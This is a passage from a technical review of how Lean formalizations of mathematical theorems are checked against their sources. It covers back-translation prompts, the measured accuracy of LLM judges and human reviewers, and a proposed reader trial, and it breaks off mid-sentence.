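Unfolding every definition would make a rendering unreadable, since Mathlib's definitions rest on many layers of other definitions. A reasonable rule is to unfold every definition written for the statement, and to unfold library definitions until they reach terms whose Lean meaning is the ordinary one. This rule still produces differences that don't matter. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the Lean code defines a "catenary ring", a ring satisfying a condition on chains of prime ideals, but also requires the ring to be Noetherian, a finiteness condition absent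 from the source text's definition. The checker called this a major inconsistency, and Wang and colleagues present the verdict as a sign of rigour. But the theorem already assumes that its ring is Noetherian, so the extra requirement doesn't change the theorem. A rendering with the definition unfolded would have raised the same false alarm, and a person would have had to notice the hypothesis to dismiss it.

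### Literal prose and spelled-out conventions

People who write renderings for readers or for training data usually want them to sound natural. Gao and colleagues had five doctoral students in mathematics criticize the translations over six rounds, then turned the criticism into more than a dozen principles for the prompt, so that the translations would match how mathematicians write. They still found the results too "rigid, repetitive, or overly precise" for training data, so they had another model produce looser variants, some of which deliberately left out conditions that a reader would take for granted.

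Another kind of variant replaced a detailed condition with a familiar concept. For example, "there is a matrix B such that AB = BA = I" became "A is non-degenerate". In a check, such rewording could hide an error. Suppose the Lean code requires only AB = I and A need not be square. The row matrix (1 0) satisfies this condition, with its transpose as B, but has no two-sided inverse. A reader could see that BA = I is missing from "there is a matrix B such that AB = I", but not from "A is invertible".

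Meek and colleagues told their blind translator to be precise about every hypothesis and quantifier, and neither to drop nor to add hypotheses. These instructions guard against the omissions that Jana and colleagues describe. But they also asked for a statement "as it would appear in a textbook", without Lean's terms or encodings. Textbooks have no notation for subtraction that stops at 0, so a model that follows this instruction will tend to write an ordinary minus sign. The prompt doesn't mention zero, rounding, or the values Lean assigns outside an operation's usual range.

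A stricter prompt can require phrases such as "natural number, including 0" and "n − 1, or 0 if n is 0". The same approach works for division, square roots and logarithms. The drawback is that these notes make the rendering longer, and most of them will concern cases that make no difference.

Fixed rules are an alternative to prompting a language model. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes a rule-based translator called Informath and disputes the common belief that such systems can produce only rigid prose. Fixed rules don't draw on famous theorems, so they cannot turn a misstated theorem into its usual version. They can still hide errors. For example, a rule that translates Lean's minus as an ordinary minus hides the difference between them every time. But correcting the rule fixes all later translations, whereas a language model may fail to follow an instruction on any given statement.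 The main drawback of a rule-based translator is that somebody has to supply suitable wording for all of Mathlib's definitions.

### One translator or several

If the model that wrote the formal statement also translates it back, it can make the same mistake twice. A model that mistakes `QuaternionGroup 1` for Q₈ will use it when formalizing and then translate it as "the quaternion group of order 8".

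*FMC*, which used back-translation to build a collection of olympiad problems, shows how hard this is to measure. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the formal statements, translated them back and judged the results. It passed a statement about a triangle even though the Lean code didn't require the angles to add up to 180° and left out part of what the problem asked. The error could have disappeared in the rendering, or the judge could have overlooked it. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini formalized and back-translated 100 problems. Eleven passed when it also judged the results, and ten passed when DeepSeek-R1 judged them. A difference of one problem is no evidence for *FMC*'s suggestion that using one model throughout inflated the first figure. The test also cannot show what difference an independent translator would have made, because the formalizer always did its own back-translation.

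When Meek and colleagues audited their own formalization, which Claude models had written in Lean, DeepSeek V4 Pro translated the code back and an OpenAI model compared the rendering with the textbook. They chose a different model family for the comparison "to avoid correlated blind spots". Jana and colleagues also use a separate model to check each English draft.

Several translators can also render the same statement. If two blind renderings disagree, at least one is wrong or vague, and someone should read the code. Agreement is weaker evidence, because language models have learned from many of the same textbooks and may make the same repair. Pairing a language model with a rule-based translator should reduce that risk, since the two have different weaknesses.

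### Three prompts for one statement

Cassini's identity is about the Fibonacci numbers, which start with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. The source text is "for every positive integer n, F(n − 1)F(n + 1) − F(n)² = (−1)ⁿ". The following Lean version has two errors.

```
theorem cassini (n : ℕ) :
    (Nat.fib n : ℤ) ^ 2 - Nat.fib (n - 1) * Nat.fib (n + 1) = (-1) ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The two terms on the left are in the wrong order, which reverses the sign. The statement also covers n = 0, where n − 1 equals 0 in Lean.

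The first prompt below is the one from *FMC*, "Convert the formal statement into natural language", applied to the code as it stands. The second follows the rules of Meek and colleagues, with the theorem's name removed. The third is stricter and contains these instructions:

- Translate the code as it stands, even if it looks false, trivial or mistaken.
- Take the variables and hypotheses in order, and give the type of each variable. For natural numbers, add "including 0".
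- For subtraction, division, roots and logarithms, state what Lean returns outside the usual range.
- Explain each defined term from the code of its definition, not from its name.
- Work out the smallest case that the hypotheses allow.

The renderings in the table are invented illustrations of what each prompt allows, not recorded outputs.

| Prompt | Rendering | Errors that a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
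| Minimal | Cassini's identity: for every positive integer n, F(n − 1)F(n + 1) − F(n)² = (−1)ⁿ. | None |
| Textbook | For every natural number n, F(n)² − F(n − 1)F(n + 1) = (−1)ⁿ, where F(k) is the k-th Fibonacci number. | The sign |
| Strict | Let n be a natural number, including 0, and let m be n − 1, or 0 if n is 0. Let F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, with each later term the sum of the two before it. Then F(n)² − F(m)F(n + 1), computed in the integers, equals (−1)ⁿ. For n = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. | The sign and the case n = 0 |

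With the minimal prompt, the name `cassini` leads the model to recite the known theorem, so both errors disappear from the rendering. The textbook rendering shows the sign error, but a reader who starts the natural numbers at 1 will find nothing else wrong. If that reader only swaps the two terms, the theorem will be true for every positive n but still false at n = 0. The strict rendering shows that the theorem also needs the hypothesis `0 < n`.

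A careful model might do better than this with the first prompt, and a careless one might repair the statement even with the third. No experiment has tested the strict wording. It also lists only traps its author already knew about, which is why the last instruction is there. That instruction would expose, for instance, the faulty definition of polynomial growth, whose bound fails at n = 0 even though every operation has its usual meaning.

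## Comparing the rendering with the source, and how many errors this catches

After a translator produces a rendering, a person or a judge has to decide whether it makes the same claim as the source text. Measurements of how well this works vary widely, depending on the models, how many bad statements the test contains, and whether each problem has one candidate or many to choose from.

### The comparison step

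A careful comparison starts by splitting both texts into objects, hypotheses and conclusion, and setting the parts side by side. Here is the comparison for the ProofNet exercise about groups with 312 elements.

| | Source text | Rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A group G | A group G |
| Hypothesis | G has 312 elements | G has 312 elements |
| Conclusion | For some prime p dividing 312, G has a normal Sylow p-subgroup | For some natural number p, G has a normal Sylow p-subgroup |

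The conclusions differ, so the next step is to check whether each text implies the other. The source implies the rendering because a prime is a natural number, but the rendering doesn't imply the source because p could be 1. The formal statement is therefore weaker than the source, and the comparison should flag it.

The list helps a reader notice a missing condition, and the two questions show whether the difference makes the theorem stronger or weaker, which is easy to get wrong. Meek and colleagues warn their judge that an added hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, but they get the reverse case wrong. One of their Lean theorems drops a hypothesis that the textbook states but the result doesn't need. Under their rules, this theorem is "stronger", but they endorse the grade "different".

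Their judge also has to allow for context. If the preceding paragraph of the textbook states that a function is Lipschitz, a rendering that includes this has not added an assumption. Several Lean theorems may also together cover one textbook theorem, for example by treating x < 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. The prompt goes too far here by accepting sets of theorems that omit some cases, even though another of its rules rejects statements that cover only part of the source's range.

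A back-translation check can miss an error because the rendering doesn't preserve it or because the judge overlooks it when comparing the rendering with the source. If 80% of errors survive in the rendering and the judge notices 90% of those, the check catches 72%. Comparing the Lean code directly with the source avoids losing errors in the rendering, but requires the judge to understand the code.

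### Herald's check on miniF2F

Gao and colleagues automated both the back-translation and the comparison to test Herald, a model that translates English into Lean. When a candidate Lean statement compiled, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, a small mathematical model, translated it back into English, and DeepSeek-V2.5 compared the rendering with the source. *FMC* used DeepSeek-R1 for both steps.

Ospanov and colleagues reran Herald's check on miniF2F with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V3, and also had Lean experts grade the translations. They tested two translators, Herald and Kimina, with either one or 128 candidates per problem. These are the results for the test half of the original benchmark.

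| Translator | Candidates per problem | Check accepted | Experts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

With 128 candidates per problem, the check rejected 2.5% of Herald's translations, while experts rejected 37.3%. These figures would put the check's recall at 7% at most if they described the same outputs, but they don't. The check could accept any of the 128 candidates, while the experts read only the first one that compiled. If that candidate was bad and a later one was good, the check and the experts could both be correct. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that Herald's accuracy is 66%, not the reported 97%, but part of that gap arises because the check and the experts graded different outputs.

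When there is only one candidate translation, the check and the experts grade the same output, and the check is too strict. It accepted fewer translations than the experts did in seven of the eight comparisons that Ospanov and colleagues report. It rejected 41.4% of Kimina's translations, while the experts rejected only 11.9%. Even if it caught every translation the experts rejected, only about 29% of its rejections would have been correct.

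Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge hallucinates more when it has more candidates to grade. But the same pattern would appear if the judge's error rate stayed constant, because each additional candidate gives it another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates. If all 128 candidates for a problem are bad and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 99.9%.

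A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline's translations are correct when the pipeline keeps trying until something passes. On miniF2F-v2c, where the source texts don't give the answer, the experts accepted 75.4% of Kimina's translations, down from 90.6%, while the check still accepted 98.4%.

### A direct judge and a blind judge on one textbook

Meek and colleagues ran direct comparison and back-translation on the same statements. Their main subject was their own Lean version of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. It covers 96 of the book's 175 numbered statements, and 95 of those received grades in both checks. In the direct check, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared each Lean statement with the textbook. In the back-translation check, the same model wrote a blind rendering, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compared it with the source.

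They also graded two projects released by other teams. RepoProver is a formalization of a textbook on algebraic combinatorics. M2F covers several texts, but its Lean files didn't include the original wording, so all but 30 of its 1,864 statements were compared with comments that M2F had generated. The M2F results therefore mostly show whether its Lean statements agree with its own comments.

| Project | Direct check: "different" | Back-translation: "different" | Same verdict |
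|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 40 of 95 (42%) | 38 of 95 (40%) | 72.6% |
| M2F | 463 of 1,864 (25%) | 447 of 1,722 (26%) | 74.7% |
| RepoProver | 253 of 1,438 (18%) | 258 of 1,341 (19%) | 78.4% |

The two checks found nearly the same error rates but often disagreed about which statements were wrong. For the numerical analysis book, they agreed on 72.6% of the statements and gave different verdicts on the other 26. The totals imply that the direct check alone flagged 14 of those 26 and back-translation alone flagged 12, while both flagged a different 26 statements and neither flagged the remaining 43.

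Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two checks that flagged 42% and 40% of statements at random would agree on 52% of them. For RepoProver, where most statements passed, chance would produce about 70% agreement, and the observed 78.4% is only about 8 points higher. If the statements that only one check graded were typical, each check flagged only about four in ten of the RepoProver statements that the other flagged. Meek and colleagues argue that the agreement makes it less likely that the error rates are artifacts of the judges. That may be fair for the overall rates, but the agreement lends little support to any single verdict.

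Nobody ruled on the 26 disagreements, so it isn't known which check was right. But two of the authors regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts, ten acceptances and ten flags, and agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the flags. The confirmed errors included a definition that covered only one of the textbook's three quantities, theorems with extra hypotheses, and a result about n × n matrices that the Lean code proved only for n from 1 to 7.

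Both false alarms involved a common practice in Mathlib. The textbook calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds the size of all its powers, but the Lean definition takes the constant as an input.

```
def PowerBounded {A : Type*} [SeminormedRing A]
    (M : ℝ) (a : A) : Prop :=
  ∀ k : ℕ, ‖a ^ k‖ ≤ M
```

Writing "there is an M such that `PowerBounded M a`" gives the textbook's property, but the judge treated M as an additional requirement and graded the definition "different".

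The 20 regraded verdicts give a rough estimate of back-translation's accuracy. If they are typical, about 32 of the direct judge's 40 flags were real errors, and the statements it accepted contained few errors or none. Back-translation flagged 26 of those 40 statements. Up to eight of the 26 could be false alarms, so back-translation caught between 18 and 26 of the 32 errors, a recall of 56% to 81%. It also flagged 12 statements that the direct judge accepted. These would be mostly false alarms, which puts its precision between 47% and 68%.

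This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a sample of ten. Even if a quarter of the direct judge's acceptances were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. Any such errors could be among the 12 statements that only back-translation flagged, in which case back-translation caught errors that the direct judge missed.

The two judges were also different models with somewhat different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of back-translation. Only the back-translation judge was told that a theorem about a more abstract type of object counts as "stronger", which may be why it gave that grade to 152 RepoProver statements while the direct judge gave it to 12. Isolating the effect would require using the same judge and rules with and without back-translation, and having experts settle the disagreements.

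### Judges that read the Lean code

Researchers have used human labels to test direct comparison more thoroughly. *Beyond Compilation* uses 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation passes if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro score it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

The largest human review covers the output of an agent that was built on GPT-5.2 and could search Mathlib and run Lean. Of its 198 translations that compiled, the judges accepted 131 and rejected 67. Three reviewers read all 67 rejected translations, and the majority found 54 of them unfaithful, so the judges' rejections had a precision of 81%. Another reviewer read a random sample of 70 accepted translations and found three unfaithful. At that rate, the 131 accepted translations include about six unfaithful ones, so the judges caught roughly 54 of 60 unfaithful translations, a recall of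 90%.

One of the errors they caught is in a theorem about matrix groups. The source text says that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean version's hypotheses. That set doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10, but Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave it 10. The natural rendering, "closed under products and inverses", would hide the error.

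The same paper reports 91.5% agreement with human reviewers on 59 translations by the prover Aristotle. Six didn't compile, so they needed no judge. The reviewers found six of the other 53 unfaithful. The judges caught four of these and wrongly rejected three faithful ones. Six errors are too few to estimate recall reliably.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report a much lower precision of 0.24 for GPT-5.2, but they count differently. They scored each of the six kinds of error separately, so their figures cover 552 verdicts on 92 problems. The prompt tells the model to answer "no" if the statement has an error of some other kind, so a real error that the model assigns to the wrong kind is counted as a false alarm.

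The reported recall, precision and accuracy imply about 84 real errors and 320 flags, or three to four flags per problem. A reviewer who followed up every flag would probably have to read most of the collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly better precision, at 0.30, and a recall of 0.87. Both models were much better at spotting wrong definitions or missing conditions than errors of logical structure, such as contradictory hypotheses.

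*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of a source text and a Lean statement, half of them bad. Gemini-2.5-Pro caught 82.8% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the good ones. GPT-4o, an older model, caught 40% of the bad ones. These figures overstate the judges' ability, because 50 of the 250 bad statements don't compile and come with Lean's error message. If both models caught all 50, Gemini caught 78.5% of the other 200 and GPT-4o caught 25%.

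Peng and colleagues also trained their own judges, which made them more likely to flag both bad and good statements. Training raised the recall of one open model, Qwen3-32B, from 75.2% to 85.6%, but the share of good statements it wrongly flagged rose from 4.0% to 11.6%. An older model of similar size improved from 54.4% to 83.6% recall, but after training it rejected about 40% of good statements.

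ProofNetVerif is a larger test set. Its annotators labelled only 1,142 of the 3,752 candidates faithful, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 70% of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure on this set. Poiroux and colleagues used it to test BEq+, a program that compares a candidate with a trusted formal statement by trying to prove each from the other with standard tactics. BEq+ succeeded for 48.3% of the faithful candidates, so someone who reread every candidate it failed to match would have to reread more than half of the faithful ones.

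| Check | Test | Recall | Precision | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | Agent's translations, *Beyond Compilation* | About 90% | 81% | 30% |
| Direct: GPT-5.2, by kind of error | 92 problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 91% | 24% | About 15% of verdicts |
| Direct: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 500 pairs, Peng and colleagues | 83% | 95% | 50% |
| Direct: Qwen3-32B after training | 500 pairs, Peng and colleagues | 86% | 88% | 50% |
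| Back-translation: DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b | Numerical analysis, Meek and colleagues | Roughly 56–81% | Roughly 47–68% | Roughly 34% |
| Back-translation: InternLM2 and DeepSeek-V3 | Kimina, one candidate, Ospanov and colleagues | Unknown | At most 29% | 12% |

Direct comparison scores higher than back-translation, but the two methods were mostly tested with different models on different statements. The back-translation figures are also the least certain in the table. There is no good evidence yet that adding a rendering helps an automated judge catch more errors, though a rendering may still help a person who can't read Lean.

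Newer models have had some testing as direct judges. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash examined the 225 statements with two provable answers, and each recognized 83% of them as unfaithful. *Beyond Compilation* tested a two-stage review in which Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, examined each translation and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked its findings. On 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, the review found 47 of the 57 that human reviewers considered unfaithful and flagged four of the 12 that they considered faithful. Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong, which the human reviewers had missed. The back-translation tests used older or smaller judges, the newest being gpt-oss-120b.

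### Why agreement is weak evidence

Judges tend to miss the same errors, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence that a statement is faithful. If two judges each missed 10% of errors and their misses were independent, both would miss the same error only 1% of the time, and their agreement would be strong evidence.

In *Beyond Compilation*, a human reviewer read 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted and found three bad ones. Gemini, the second judge, accepted all three, and the only two it rejected were faithful. Across all the systems in the paper, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both judges to agree changed very little.

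The overlap is clearer among the 225 statements with two provable answers. Both judges called 17 of them faithful. Even if exactly one judge missed each of the remaining 21, the two made 55 misses in total, counting the 17 twice, or about 12% each on average. Independent judges with those miss rates would be expected to miss at most three or four of the same statements, about a fifth of the 17 that both judges missed.

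This overlap could come from similar training data, or some errors may just be harder to see. People miss some of the same errors. One Aristotle translation concerns an infinite series and uses Mathlib's `HasSum`, which requires the terms to have the same sum in any order. For real numbers, this is equivalent to absolute convergence, so the hypothesis rules out series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose sum depends on the order. The source text doesn't have this restriction. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and a later check in Lean exposed the error.

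Back-translation can have the same problem. A translator would naturally write "the series b has sum t" for `HasSum b t`. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal the error, because everyone who read that rendering would lack the same information. Several independent renderings would help only if at least one translator knew what `HasSum` requires and said so.

A different kind of check, such as the two-answer test, is more useful than another judge because its limits depend little on what a language model can read easily.

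### When bad statements are rare

A judge's flags become less reliable as the statements improve, even if the judge itself doesn't change. *Beyond Compilation* gives a formula for this. Let e be the share of statements that are bad, m the share of bad statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of good statements that it rejects. Then the precision of its flags is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

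Suppose m and f are both 10%, which is close to what the paper found for its two judges on the agent's translations. If 30% of the statements are bad, 79% of the judge's flags are right. If a better formalizer gets only 1% wrong, only 8% of the flags are right, and for every 1,000 statements a reviewer has to read 108 flagged ones to find nine errors.

The paper found much the same thing when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that had compiled, but the two-stage review classified only four of these (7%) as translation errors. It attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faulty source texts, and seven to both. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work here, and the review had missed about one error in six when tested against human labels. Correcting for this miss rate would add only about one translation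 error to the four.

Some of the judge's mistakes are not a matter of opinion. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these pairs, the translations were identical, but the judge gave the text 10 the first time and 2 the second. Another source text mistakenly said that two continuous functions from X to Y that agree on a dense set must be equal if X is Hausdorff; the condition should be that Y is Hausdorff. Both models translated this error faithfully, but GPT-5.2 gave one translation 10 and the other 4.

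Repeating the grading removes only some of these false alarms. After grading each translation five more times, GPT-5.2 still rejected 37 of the 50 that the review had not classified as errors. Relying on the majority vote would also have missed two of the four real errors that the check had found.

Giving the judge Mathlib's definitions didn't help either. Human reviewers had judged 16 of the earlier rejected translations faithful, and GPT-5.2 accepted eight of these, the same eight with or without the definitions. This seems to conflict with the result of Wang and colleagues, whose checker caught far more flawed statements when it had definitions. But GPT-5.2 rejected 57 of the 58 unfaithful translations in this test even without the definitions, so the definitions could have helped it catch at most one more.

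A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, helped a little. It also rejected all four real errors, along with 29 of the other translations it graded. A reviewer who read only the translations both judges rejected would have found the same four errors by reading 33 translations instead of 54.

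## Whether renderings help human reviewers

A person has to read whatever an automated judge flags, and often some of what it accepts. A plain English rendering seems likely to help that person find errors, but it could also make a bad statement look familiar and therefore right. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial in which reviewers looked for errors in formal theorem statements with and without renderings. The nearest evidence comes from students checking translations of their own proofs, programmers checking assertions about code, and people reading specifications written in formal logic.

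### Three readers

A reviewer has to understand both the Lean code and the intended meaning of the source text. Few people are good at both, and how much a rendering helps depends on which skill the reviewer lacks.

A Lean expert who doesn't know the mathematics can already read the code. A rendering puts the code and the source text into the same language, which may make a missing hypothesis easier to see, but it doesn't supply the conditions that specialists leave unstated, which this reader doesn't know. *Formal Conjectures* ranks its three levels of error by how hard they are for such a person to fix, with translation errors the easiest and errors in the source text the hardest. In Ben Green's Problem 58, for example, the code, the rendering and the source text all match, and a Lean expert would have no reason to suspect that the question is only about large N. The rendering might even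 do harm by adding another text that matches the other two.

A mathematician who can't read Lean depends entirely on the rendering. This reader may be the best person to catch the error in Problem 58 if the rendering is accurate, but can't tell whether it is. If it reads only "G has polynomial growth" where the faulty Lean definition covers just the finite groups, the theorem will look like Gromov's and the reader will approve it. A strict rendering that works out the smallest case probably helps this reader most, because it shows the effect of the Lean definition in mathematical terms they can judge.

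Reviewers who are expert in both the mathematics and the formal language need renderings least, but they still miss errors. The team that formalized theorems from the *Annals* passed 11 faulty statements out of 50. One likely reason is that people who know the intended theorem tend to see it in the code. A wrong letter, like the m in Erdős Problem 480 that should have been n, is easy to miss, and a blind rendering might draw attention to it. But if experts read the rendering instead of the code, they may miss an error that the translator silently corrected. A mathematician who can't check the code would have missed that error anyway, but the rendering may give them false confidence.

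### How projects review statements

*Formal Conjectures* requires both skills of its reviewers. Before the collection's first release in May 2025, Mathlib maintainers and outside experts also audited the general setup and the initial problems. Reviewers now use language models to compare the code directly with the source text, without back-translation. Despite these checks, 14 statements in one subset of 100 were unfaithful.

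The source-text comments in Google DeepMind's version of *MiniF2F* are a precaution that takes less work. The maintainers call these comments, taken from a competition forum and an existing dataset, "best estimates" of the original problems, so when a comment and its theorem don't match, the error may be in the comment. A comment also looks much like a rendering, but it describes the intended theorem, so someone who reads it instead of the code learns nothing about what the code actually states.

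Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 conjectures from Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Of the Lean statements, 50 came from *Formal Conjectures* and an AI pipeline wrote the other 18. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, reviewed each of those 18 for faithfulness. Where a problem was too vague to have one clear meaning, he also chose the question that best captured its spirit, which he could not have done by comparing texts.

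Few people can know the source texts better than Bloom does, so errors are more likely to come from the Lean than from a misreading of the sources. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, says that "we are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist" and that the group is looking for more expert reviewers. An accurate rendering seems most useful when reviewers know the mathematics better than they know Lean. The accuracy of the statements already matters, because the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October.

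The most detailed account of expert revision comes from theoretical computer science. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalTCS*, built a benchmark of 143 theorems from recent conference papers. Five researchers with PhD-level backgrounds did the checking. They first rewrote each theorem to stand alone, including the paper's definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the Lean, one expert checked it against the paper, and another reviewed the whole finished formalization. The initial rewriting is worth copying because it settles some of what the paper leaves implicit before anyone compares the theorem with the code.

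The experts made substantive revisions to 31% of the drafted formal statements, compared with 24% of proof outlines, 15% of formal proofs and 13% of proofs in English. Formal statements therefore needed an expert most, even though they are far shorter than the proofs. The experts also revised drafts to correct types and tidy up clumsy formulations, so the 31% is not an error rate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that experts agreed 86% of the time on short summaries of each result, 90% on the English theorems and 93% on the formal proofs. They give no figure for the formal statements. High agreement would be weak evidence anyway, because when most items are fine, two reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance.

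Reviewers need to agree about the bad statements, but they often disagree when the errors are subtle. In *Beyond Compilation*, for example, the three human reviewers disagreed about both the false theorem about sets of matrices and the series theorem with `HasSum`.

Another part of the *FormalTCS* project uses back-translation to judge whether a result is interesting, rather than whether a statement is faithful. An AI system invents theorems in Lean and translates each into a short English claim, and experts decide from the English whether the result is new and worth having. Each claim they keep is then formalized afresh from the English. Of 64 claims, six passed both expert review and the proof checker. Starting again from the English helps if the first translation was wrong, because the new Lean statement has to match the claim the experts approved rather than the old code, though someone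 still has to check that it does.

### Students checking their own proofs

The best evidence on readers who don't know Lean comes from the tutoring system LeanSide. Its back-translator receives the Lean code and any error message but not the student's proof. Guo and colleagues held two-hour sessions with 23 students from a linear algebra course, none of whom could write even a simple Lean proof. After each round of feedback, the researchers asked the students whether the English version of each step matched what they had meant. The students agreed with experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones.

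A recall of 83% from the rendering alone is impressive, but precision was probably much lower. If the students judged every step that the experts graded, they caught about 33 of the 40 unfaithful steps but also rejected about 145 of the 1,115 faithful ones, so fewer than one in five of their objections were correct. The renderings rarely looked like what the students had written, even when faithful, and the students had to work out for themselves whether the two were equivalent.

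These students also had an easier task than a benchmark reviewer, because each had written the source text and knew what it meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no program can check a formula against a person's intention, because only that person knows it. Someone reviewing another author's theorem has to infer the intention from the text. The students' steps were also short. In 11 rounds of revision, students discovered their own mistake, such as a missing transpose, because the system had corrected it and the English version therefore differed from what they had written.

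Without prompting, the students were less careful. They looked first at the steps that had failed verification and often skipped those with a green mark. In three cases a student overlooked an unfaithful step and then made an unproductive revision, usually because the system had proved the wrong claim and marked it as correct. The interface now makes students click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before they submit. Most left this until all the marks were green. A reviewer may well also be less careful when a Lean file compiles or a prover has proved the statement.

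Guo and colleagues also gave the students a five-minute introduction to Lean's syntax and had them read the code for one of their steps. Twenty of the 23 said they learned nothing more from it that they needed. The other three learned something from the comments in the code. One found that a verified step was true only because both sides equalled 0, not for the reason the student had in mind. The English version of that step did not indicate this, so even an accurate rendering can leave out what a reader most needs to know.

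Every student in the study saw renderings, so the study can't show how much they helped. An earlier evaluation from the same group can't show this either. In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues describe LeanTutor, which also shows students an English version of each formalized step so that they can follow the system without reading code. They tested it on 100 student proofs, but a language model, rather than a student, judged whether each English version matched the original step.

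### Programmers and readers of formal logic

The closest thing to the missing trial is an experiment with software. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are conditions that a program's output must satisfy. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. A faulty assertion about it does not remove repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejects the correct answer, [1].

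The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Each assertion came in five versions. One had no comment, one had an English comment that matched the assertion exactly, and the other three had comments that were too strict, too loose, or wrong in both directions. A comment that is too loose resembles a rendering that drops a condition. Each programmer judged ten assertions.

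The programmers were right about roughly 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not help overall. The programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with exact ones, but poor comments made them more confident than no comment did (4.25 out of 5, against 3.99).

This result is evidence against careless renderings, but it is weaker evidence about good ones. Only one in four of the comments was exact, so "no overall improvement" averages one useful kind of comment with three harmful kinds. The programmers could also all read Python and always had the code in front of them, so they are comparable to experts in both Lean and mathematics. The result doesn't show how a comment would affect someone who can't read the code.

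Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions with exact comments. They often matched the parts of an assertion one by one with the function's description. This method is sensible, and comparing a rendering with its source text works the same way, but when every part has a counterpart, it misses errors in how the parts work together or in unusual cases.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, compared formulas, English text and decision trees as ways to present rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for how quantities must behave over time. The 62 participants saw rules for the players in a game of capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers, and the format made no significant difference. Participants tended to answer that the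 rules guaranteed a win, and they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss.

The English in this experiment was a symbol-by-symbol translation, so participants still had to work out what the rules implied. A literal rendering of the faulty definition of polynomial growth also leaves the reader to work out its consequences. The task differed from statement review, though, because participants had no source text to compare with the rules. And a non-significant result from 62 people whose scores varied widely doesn't rule out a modest benefit from English.

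Siu and colleagues also summarize earlier research on trained readers. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists who knew Z, a specification notation, often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, such as treating a case as relevant because its wording matched a rule's. A rendering that repeats the source text's phrases could easily trigger that habit. Ben Greenman and colleagues found that students and researchers made many mistakes when translating English into a temporal logic, but did well when translating formulas into English. For trained people, then, reading the notation may not be the main difficulty, so a rendering may not help them much.

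An English description of what someone wants can be incomplete. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people who described in their own words how objects should be arranged in a box often left out requirements. When a reviewer compares an English source with its English rendering, both may be incomplete.

### A trial that would answer the question

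A direct test would give reviewers a source text together with the Lean code, a rendering, or both, and ask whether the formal statement is faithful. It should use real errors, such as the 291 corrected misformalizations in *Formal Conjectures*. Each has a faulty and a repaired version, which could be shown to different readers. Even this set is probably too easy, because someone has already found every error in it. The analysis should separate errors that a literal rendering shows from those that natural English hides, and set aside errors that are already in the source text.

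The experimenters would have to fix the translator and its prompt in advance and use every rendering it produces, including those that correct an error in the formal statement. If they selected only accurate renderings, they would measure how well people compare texts rather than how well back-translation works in practice. Readers should also have to say what is wrong, because someone can reject a bad statement for the wrong reason.

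The number of readers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose reviewers find 40% of errors from the code alone, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of judgments of bad statements needed for each format is then

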